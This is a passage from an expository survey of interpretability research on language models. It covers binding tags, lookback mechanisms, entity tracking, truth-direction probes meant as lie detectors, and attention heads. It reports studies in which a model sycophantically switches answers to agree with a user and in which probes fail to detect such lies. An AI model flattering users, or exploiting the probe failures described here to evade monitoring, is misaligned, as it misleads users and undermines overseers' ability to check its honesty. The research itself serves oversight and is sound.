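Accuracy dropped to almost zero, which means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. If the intervention had merely destroyed the information, accuracy would have dropped to about 50%. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as expected. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

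The researchers tested whether the tag is a token's position in the text. The models in this study add information about position only when attention compares two tokens, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its residual stream. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people or the two countries hardly affected the answers. This rules out exact position as the tag, but the tag could still mark whether a token belongs to the first or second pair.

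The tags also worked across tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and 33% by chance. The interventions worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families.

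Feng and Steinhardt found one exception. Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, classified film reviews after reading a list of options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". The researchers made a second list with the letters exchanged and copied into the first only its activations at the end of "Negative" and the space after it. The model's answers switched almost completely. "Negative" came first in both lists, so its tag should have been the same. The activations must therefore have held the letter itself, an arrangement the researchers call direct binding.

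In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed propositional probes for monitoring the situation a model represents. A propositional probe reads out a whole statement, such as lives(Ann, Paris), instead of a single label. Four ordinary probes for Ann, Bo, Paris and Rome would give the same results whether Ann lives in Paris and Bo in Rome or the other way around. To get the statements right, a probe must also recover the binding between each person and their city, so its design has to include an assumption about how the model encodes binding.

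### Addresses and pointers

A shared tag doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to the right word. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using short stories about what two characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

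According to this account, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID that marks it as "first" or "second". It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same IDs to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored beside it. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The first lookback retrieves only the drink's ordering ID, "second". Another lookback uses this ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

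The two-step account predicts that patching an activation from one story into another can produce an answer that is wrong for both. The researchers tested this with a second story that had new drinks and the opposite order of characters and objects, so that the answer was "tea" and tea came first. They patched the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. The answer should become "tea" if that activation holds the word, but "beer", the original story's first drink, if it holds only a pointer to the first drink. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patching layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

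In other stories, the text states that one character can see what the other does, so the first character should know about both drinks. Changing the activations at this statement affected the answer only up to layer 23, and changing the activations at the question and answer affected it only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither change affected the answer alone, but making both did. A mechanism in which an address and a pointer must match would produce this gap.

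Each story in these experiments had two characters and two objects, and the experiments used only stories the model had answered questions about correctly. With only two of each, "first" and "second" are enough to identify any answer.

### Three ways to find the same word

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on longer lists, with up to 20 groups. They suspected that models combine the order of the groups with two other kinds of information. A positional mechanism finds a group by its position in the list, such as second. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the name in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

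All three give the same answer on an ordinary question, so the researchers designed pairs of texts to separate them:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Second text:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the activation at the last token of the second text and patched it into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

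| What the activation carries | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical content: the group with Ann | ale |
| Pointer: the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant to the question | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, position almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, position explained only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first. In "Ann loves pie", for example, the activation at "Ann" can't contain "pie", which comes later, so a search for "pie" can't find "Ann" directly. The model needs a pointer from "pie" back to "Ann".

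The patch might have produced the answer "pie" by copying the word. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which isn't in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The activation at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the original text.

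They then fitted a simple formula to the model's scores. The score for group i is

wₚ · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve around p, wider for groups in the middle of the list, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Using only the exact position gave 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. That comparison is a little unfair to the positional account, because it allows no near misses. The bell curve alone reached between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Position therefore explains a good deal, but not enough by itself.

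The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise as the researchers added more irrelevant text between the groups. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### What happens when objects move

None of these binding studies requires a model to update a fact. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

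If a model keeps a record of the whole situation, a probe should be able to read the location of every object from a single activation. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token for the box of each mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, with chance at about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were almost 90% accurate, with chance at 50%. The first task is harder, but accuracy on it is still far below what one would expect from a complete record. The model also didn't seem to apply the instructions one at a time from layer to layer, since earlier states of the box were no easier to read in earlier layers.

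Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel after it reads which box the question is about. The Othello network's activations, by contrast, contained the current board. That network had to predict a legal move at every step, so an up-to-date board was always useful. A model that reads about seven boxes rarely needs the contents of all of them.

The model used a mechanism similar to a lookback for objects put into a box. It marked removed objects with a tag that made their names less likely as answers. Probes could detect this tag at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, but erasing it at the object's name in early layers made the model list the object again. The model therefore represented which object had left which box, but used only the information that the object had been removed.

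This shortcut works as long as each object appears in only one box and never returns. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail otherwise, and tested the models on 300 texts of each kind below. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
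| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in the best single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two kinds of text. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's errors with the returning peach, where the model must also get the order of the instructions right. The successful predictions are good evidence for the removal tag, because the original test texts contained no such cases.

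### Telling the forms apart

The accounts differ on which part of the network holds the information and when, so a method designed for one account can miss information held in the way another describes.

| Assumed form | How the model would encode that Ann lives in Paris | Test |
|---|---|---|
| State at the entity's token | The activation at "Paris" also contains Ann | Copy it from "Bo lives in Paris, Ann lives in Rome". The tag is the same but the person differs, so the answer should change only under this account |
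| Shared tag | "Ann" and "Paris" carry the same tag | Exchange only the tags of the two cities. The answers should switch |
| Retrieval on demand | The last token receives the city only after a question about Ann | Probe the last token for everyone's city, then for Ann's alone. Only the second probe should succeed |

The last two forms are compatible. A model can attach tags as it reads and postpone the search until a question arrives, which is roughly what a lookback does. The activations then contain information about every person, spread over many tokens. Low probe accuracy at the last token rules out a complete, linearly readable summary there, but doesn't show that the model has lost the information about the other people.

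### Objects or only words?

Even a model that answered every question about the boxes might be tracking words rather than things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Williams (2025) describes their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one, so it seems wrong to say that it understands the message at all.

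Bender and Koller wrote about understanding language, but Williams points out that the same problem arises for internal representations. Bender and Koller's argument is strongest if an internal state can represent a coconut only through some causal or informational link to coconuts. A text-trained model might have an indirect link, since people sometimes say "coconut" when one is nearby. But people also often talk about absent, imaginary and future things, so the link is weak.

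A common reply is that representation can rest on structure instead. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if we can match the states to the things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. A map represents a city partly in this way. Williams cites a 2021 study of BERT and two similar models by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, in which words for similar colours tended to have similar activations. The match with human colour perception was modest but statistically significant, although the models had never received a colour as input.

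Correspondence alone is weak evidence of representation, because almost any set of states can be matched to almost any set of things under some relation. Philosophers who defend structural accounts therefore add that the system must use the correspondence, and that its success at a task must depend on how well the two match. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of navigation the rat uses this pattern to find short routes. If the pattern matched the surroundings less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

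A correspondence between a language model's activations and the world could be a coincidence, or a side effect of the activations matching something else. Words for similar colours probably occur in similar sentences, so activations that mirror patterns of word use would also mirror colours to some extent. The condition of use doesn't remove this difficulty, because a text-trained model's task is to predict text. Williams concludes that such models may represent the world, but that showing this requires evidence about which structure explains their success.

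Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They take five conditions from leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet each one. The conditions include that internal states carry information, affect behaviour and mirror the structure of what they represent. Williams's requirement is harder to meet than these conditions taken separately, because the structure that mirrors the world must also explain the model's success. Finding colour geometry in one study and causal effects in another would not be enough to show this.

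Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, emphasise that a model can recognise one thing under many descriptions. The Golden Gate Bridge element in Claude 3 Sonnet isn't tied to one word, since it responded to "the coloured bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. But Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, so it isn't a text-only system like the octopus.

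The binding experiments meet the condition of use better than the colour studies do. The tags are paired in the same way as the people and cities, and swapping the tags changes the answers accordingly. But the tags may reflect the order in which the text mentions people, which is a fact about the text rather than about the people. Two objects with the same name make a better test, because a model that tracks only words cannot tell them apart. In the example with two pills, CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill in more than half the texts, as a model that tracked only the word might. Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake in 27%, so it must often have told the pills apart, perhaps by their boxes.

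## Do language models represent truth and falsehood?

A model that represents where Ann lives has the information needed to reject the false sentence "Ann lives in Rome". But it may not represent the sentence as false, or represent a false sentence about arithmetic in the same way. Many researchers have looked for a truth direction, a direction in activation space with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. If one exists, researchers could use a probe as a lie detector, comparing what a model represents as true with what it writes.

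### Four properties that usually coincide

A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might track whether a sentence is true, whether the model treats it as true, whether people commonly say it, or whether the model is about to assert it. The table gives plausible values for a small language model.

| Sentence and setting | True | Model treats it as true | People commonly say it | Model is about to assert it |
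|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", after a plain question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", after a plain question | no | no | yes | no |
| "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", after a plain question | yes | perhaps not | no | perhaps not |
| "Paris is in Australia", after an instruction to lie | no | no | no | yes |

The four properties normally agree for sentences like "Paris is in France" and for obvious falsehoods like "Paris is in Australia", so a probe trained on such sentences could have learned any of them. A lie detector must compare the second property with the fourth. But the labels in most datasets record only the first, because researchers know whether a sentence is true but not whether the model represents it as true.

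### Two ways to find a direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took the average activation μ⁺ for true statements and the average μ⁻ for false ones, and used the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new activation h gets the score θ · (h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. If μ⁺ = (3, 1) and μ⁻ = (1, 3), then θ = (2, −2) and m = (2, 2). An activation of (4, 1) scores 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 6, which counts as true.

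Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt had proposed a method without labels in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It starts from pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the two statements scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from scoring every statement 0.5.

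| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Even if the model were only 60% sure of a statement, training would push the probe's score from 0.6 towards 0.99, so the probe's scores don't measure the model's confidence. Because the last two rows have the same loss, the method can't determine which end of the direction stands for "true".

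### What else satisfies the condition

The simplest alternative explanation is that the probe detects the word "not" rather than truth. A probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it has zero loss. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement's activation, and did the same for the negated statements. This removes any constant difference between the two groups.

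Many other properties still compete with truth, because the loss is zero for any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one statement from each, and all have the same loss, including the one that picks every true statement and the one that picks every false statement. For example, in a pair about the earth's shape, "a flat-earther would say this" holds for exactly one statement, just as "this is true" does. A linear probe can make only the choices that the activations allow, so the method depends on truth being the most prominent property of this kind.

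Hänni, writing for a team of six, describes contrast-consistent search as a way to find a concept from the relations it satisfies. Researchers list these relations, then search for a feature that satisfies them too. Adding more relations would narrow the search. For example, a model that treats "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also treat "Q" as true. But a feature could obey every rule of logic and still track what is true in a consistent novel rather than in the real world. Hänni therefore advises researchers to check whether a more natural concept satisfies the same relations and, if so, to add relations that exclude it.

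Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. The exception was GPT-J, which scored 62.1% and was the only model in their study built, like today's chatbots, to process text strictly from left to right. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, using simple factual statements and their negations. Linear probes reached a loss between 0.002 and 0.004, about what a probe would get by assigning a probability of 0.95 to one statement in each pair and 0.05 to the other, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The probes had found a feature that met the condition almost perfectly but had little to do with truth.

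### Why "not" defeats a probe

Probes trained on labelled statements can fail on negated statements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained non-linear probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes did well, which suggested a general representation of truth, but the datasets contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than chance across tests on negated scientific facts and negated statements about companies. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data helped little with the negated scientific facts. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negations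 were included.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. They proposed that the activation is roughly

h ≈ average + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a second direction whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not".

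| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city and the country match, with or without "not". In statements without "not", it is the same as τ, so a probe trained only on those statements can't separate the two directions and learns a mixture of both.

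Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and q. A probe based on the difference of means for plain statements then points along (g, q). A true negated statement is at (g, −q), so its score is proportional to g² − q². If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negated statements correctly, and if the lengths are equal, it does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, it gets them systematically wrong, as five of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did more often than not. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, but Levinstein and Herrmann had only 550 negated statements and more than 6,000 plain ones, too few negated statements to cancel t_P.

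Bürger and colleagues used a classifier based on this account to distinguish clear truths from clear lies using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The classifier was 94% accurate, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the two-dimensional picture depends on the layer. They trained linear probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes at later layers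 ranked them correctly. The model apparently represents the association between Paris and France in early layers and combines it with "not" only in later ones. t_P therefore looks more like a stage in the computation than a permanent part of how the model encodes truth.

### From cities to counting

Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks of increasing difficulty. Some statements required only facts about cities. Others required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", or arithmetic with one, two or three operations. All the results below are from layer 25.

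| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | City statements, including negated and joined ones | 0.96 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | New examples of the same task | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

At this layer, a probe trained on plain city statements also transferred well to negated and joined statements, and to lists of two cities, where the model can check each city without counting. Its performance dropped on lists of three or more cities. The 0.82 in the third row shows that the activations contain information about whether a five-city count is correct, but the probe trained on two cities misses most of it.

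These failures are hard to interpret because the researchers did not compare the probes with the model's answers. A small model may well miscount, and if it represents the wrong count as correct, a perfect probe for what the model represents as true should disagree with the label. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a direction that tracks truth itself, but weaker evidence against one that tracks what the model represents as true. Harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the scores.

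The prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for city statements was almost perpendicular to the one for bare statements. Transfer from one-step arithmetic to city statements improved from 0.96 to 1.0. A likely reason is that a model can continue a text without judging whether its last sentence was true, so it may judge weakly or not at all until someone asks.

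Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. This limits what one can conclude from failures in small models, and Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

### Different kinds of truth, and lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. A probe that classifies "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true can't be tracking only what is true of the real world, so this is some evidence that the probes track something looser, such as what a well-informed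 speaker would say in context.

The same probes did only slightly better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with an introduction in which the user claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics and to believe the answer was A. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its judgement, in which case there was no lie for the probe to detect.

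In the other test, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements now went against the user's expectation, so the researchers labelled them as lies. On these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for meeting the user's expectation should score near 1. The actual score was 0.55, which is close to neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. But the direction cannot represent the truth of the sentence itself, because the probe has to place true statements at one end for ordinary facts and at the other end under the dishonest prompt. A better description would be "honest, given what the user asked for". The probe may also have succeeded by adding up several narrower directions, as the researchers themselves note.

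They did find narrower directions. Using iterative nullspace projection, they removed five directions that worked for all kinds of data, then others shared by only some kinds. For each kind, they could still find directions that classified its own statements accurately but did little better than chance on the other kinds. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

This may reconcile earlier results that seemed to conflict. Waïss Azizian and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary angle between two probes w_A and w_B is misleading, because activations barely vary along most dimensions. They weight it by the covariance Σ of the test data:

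(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Two probes with directions w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) look almost opposite, because the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. But if the data has variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, weighting the cosine by variance gives 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, so the two probes would rank most examples similarly. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, it is a good reason not to treat right angles alone as evidence of separate representations.

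Chat training also made probes for ordinary truths worse at detecting sycophantic answers. Their AUROC was 0.74 in Llama 70B and 8B before this training, and 0.62 and 0.59 after it. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophancy and ordinary truth may help explain why chat models flatter more. The lower scores would also be expected if chat models had learned to give users' claims more weight as evidence.

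*Reasoning Theater* (2026) also looked directly for the answer a model is about to give, using models that write out long reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance. Probes that learned a weighted average over many tokens succeeded, for example in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers. In that setting, the hypothesis that one token's activation holds the answer was wrong about where the answer is held. A truth probe at the final full stop could also be reading the wrong place. Conversely, Ying and colleagues cite work by Xianxuan Long and colleagues in which truth probes tracked the output a model had been told to produce, even when that output was false.

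### Statements nobody can label

A probe with two labels must place every statement somewhere between "true" and "false", so a middling score could mean ignorance, controversy or a failed presupposition. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is either true or false, but nobody knows which. "Humans have free will" may have no agreed answer, and "The present King of France is bald" arguably has no truth value because France has no king. Contrast-consistent search makes the problem worse because the second term of its loss rewards a confident choice even where none is justified.

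Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad responded in 2025 by training probes with more than two classes, including one for statements that are neither true nor false. For such statements, this is a better structural hypothesis than a single line from false to true. But the probes still need labels, which are hard to agree on for controversial claims, and those are the claims for which people would most like to know whether a model represents them as true.

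Researchers can at least check whether a probe is consistent without knowing the answer. For example, it should give opposite labels to the claims that the number of stars is even and that it is odd. They can also test whether a probe is robust without needing new facts. In 2025 Patrick Haller and colleagues made statements look less like ordinary text and found that truth probes were fragile. This result is relevant to the third property in the first table, since a sentence that people commonly say also tends to have a familiar form.

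### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) ask when it would be useful to call an internal representation a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. There would be little reason to explain a model's success by beliefs if that success didn't depend on getting things right. A representation can meet this standard without being accurate on every question. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy.

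Coherence means that a model's representation of truth is logically consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same truth value. It must also extend to combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Contrast-consistent search uses a small part of this standard as its training objective, and its failures show why coherence alone isn't enough.

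Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein require this partly for a practical reason: if every subject needed its own probe, nobody could read a model's beliefs about a subject without already having labelled examples from it. They allow that a more complicated method could count as uniform if it worked generally, such as one that looked in later layers for more complex sentences. The results on counting and on different layers make such a method more plausible than one fixed direction.

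A representation meets the use condition if it helps determine the output in the way a belief should. This goes further than Harding's condition of the same name, because a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive can both use the knowledge that Paris is in France, but they would write different things. By contrast, changing the representation of a subject from plural to singular should make the verb singular.

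Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a candidate truth direction by asking it to judge whether a statement was true or false and moving its activation along that direction. If the model's judgements get worse, it was relying on something encoded along the direction. But a direction that only made "True" more likely as the next word would produce a similar result, so a stronger test needs tasks in which the model doesn't name a truth value.

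Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% larger, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for monitoring need not be one the model uses.

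### Beliefs in single heads

Most of this work looks for truth in the residual stream, but in 2023 Kenneth Li, who had led the original Othello study, and colleagues examined individual attention heads. They trained a separate linear probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote, which made its answers more truthful. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses a similar method on models that process both images and text, but trains the probes to identify what a character believes, which may differ from what is true. Probes on many heads could do this. A head selected this way may therefore carry information about someone's belief without representing that belief as true.

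In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes with controls to test the residual stream and individual attention heads against Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied to other datasets | Moderate |
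| Uniformity | Directions learned from varied data | Consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering along probe directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The moderate score for coherence is the most important limitation, because the early probes failed on that standard. The result for uniformity depends on training with varied data. Like the combined probe of Ying and colleagues, it shows that a shared direction exists, but a probe trained on one subject may still miss it. The result for use, a reliable change in behaviour, is compatible with the small and partly harmful effects that Ying and colleagues measured, since an intervention can reliably change answers without improving them.

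Results were particularly encouraging for attention heads, possibly because a head's output contains much less than the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and collects the output of every earlier component, while each head contributes through only 128. If a head compares a statement with stored facts, a probe on it would have fewer unrelated features to pick up, and steering it would disturb less of the model. Selection could also explain some of the results. The model has 1,024 heads, and the best probe will look good partly by luck unless researchers choose the head on one set of statements and test it on another.

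Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by what it does, including how it responds to information and guides action, rather than by what it is made of. On such accounts, a pattern in a few attention heads could be a belief. The finding that coherence is only moderate would matter a good deal, though human beliefs aren't fully coherent either.

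### Belief without behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to matching an internal state to a list of features. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can be accurate, fairly coherent, present across many subjects and effective in guiding action, so a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they vary, since belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe models in many settings, and that probes are too coarse to replace such observation.

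Herrmann and Levinstein had given the opposite reason for looking inside a language model, arguing that its behaviour provides little evidence of what it believes. Economists can find out what a person thinks by offering bets, but this doesn't work on a model because it can't collect winnings. However, researchers can read and change any of the model's activations, and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point in their defence of attributing beliefs and desires to language models.

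The first part of this reply has become weaker. Friedman and Duede point out that models now search the web, run code and send e-mails, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study. The second part is correct but easy to overstate, because researchers can have access to all the numbers without knowing how to decode them. The two sides also partly agree. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires evidence from behaviour, and Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, only the idea that these methods could provide most of the answer.

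Probes could help separate belief from acceptance if researchers varied the evidence and the stakes separately. In 2025 Stefan Schouten and colleagues showed that adding a premise before a statement can shift a probe's reading of whether the statement is true, as one would expect of a state that responds to evidence. A companion test would keep the evidence fixed and change only the consequences of a mistake, for example by telling the model that a wrong answer about a drug's dose could kill a patient. If the reading changed with the premise but not with the stakes, acceptance would be a poor explanation of it.

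## Are attention heads meaningful units?

Researchers have credited individual attention heads with copying names, linking verbs to their objects and, in Mendozza and Søgaard's work, holding beliefs. Such claims usually assume that a head performs only one function and that no other head performs it. This is a structural hypothesis about components, and researchers can test it the same way they test hypotheses about directions.

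### What one head computes

Ferrando and colleagues write the output of a head at position i as a sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_OV

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, written as a row vector, and d is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. W_QK combines the query and key matrices and determines which positions the head attends to. W_OV combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head copies from those positions.

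Suppose a head at "she" can attend only to "Anna" and "tea", with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If W_OV turns the vector at "Anna" into (1, 0) and the one at "tea" into (0, 1), the head adds (0.88, 0.12) to the residual stream at "she". With a different W_QK, the head might attend mostly to "tea", and with a different W_OV, it might copy something else about Anna.

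Heads are attractive units partly because they are the only components that move information between tokens, so any explanation of how one word affects the prediction after another has to involve them. Researchers can also remove a head and see what changes, and its attention weights make it easy to see which tokens it reads. But each layer adds its heads' outputs together, so two heads can share a job and one head can have several.

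### Induction heads

The best-known example of a head with a clear job is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After A B … A, it predicts B. In a story about Aunt Sally, it works as follows when the word "Aunt" appears for the second time:

1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer has already attended to the previous token and copied information from it. The activation at "Sally" now also encodes that the previous token was "Aunt".
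2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys that encode "the previous token was Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The head copies "Sally" into the residual stream, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

The rule works for any A and B, even pairs that never occurred in training. It normally needs two layers, because in the first layer the key at "Sally" can't yet contain information about the word before it.

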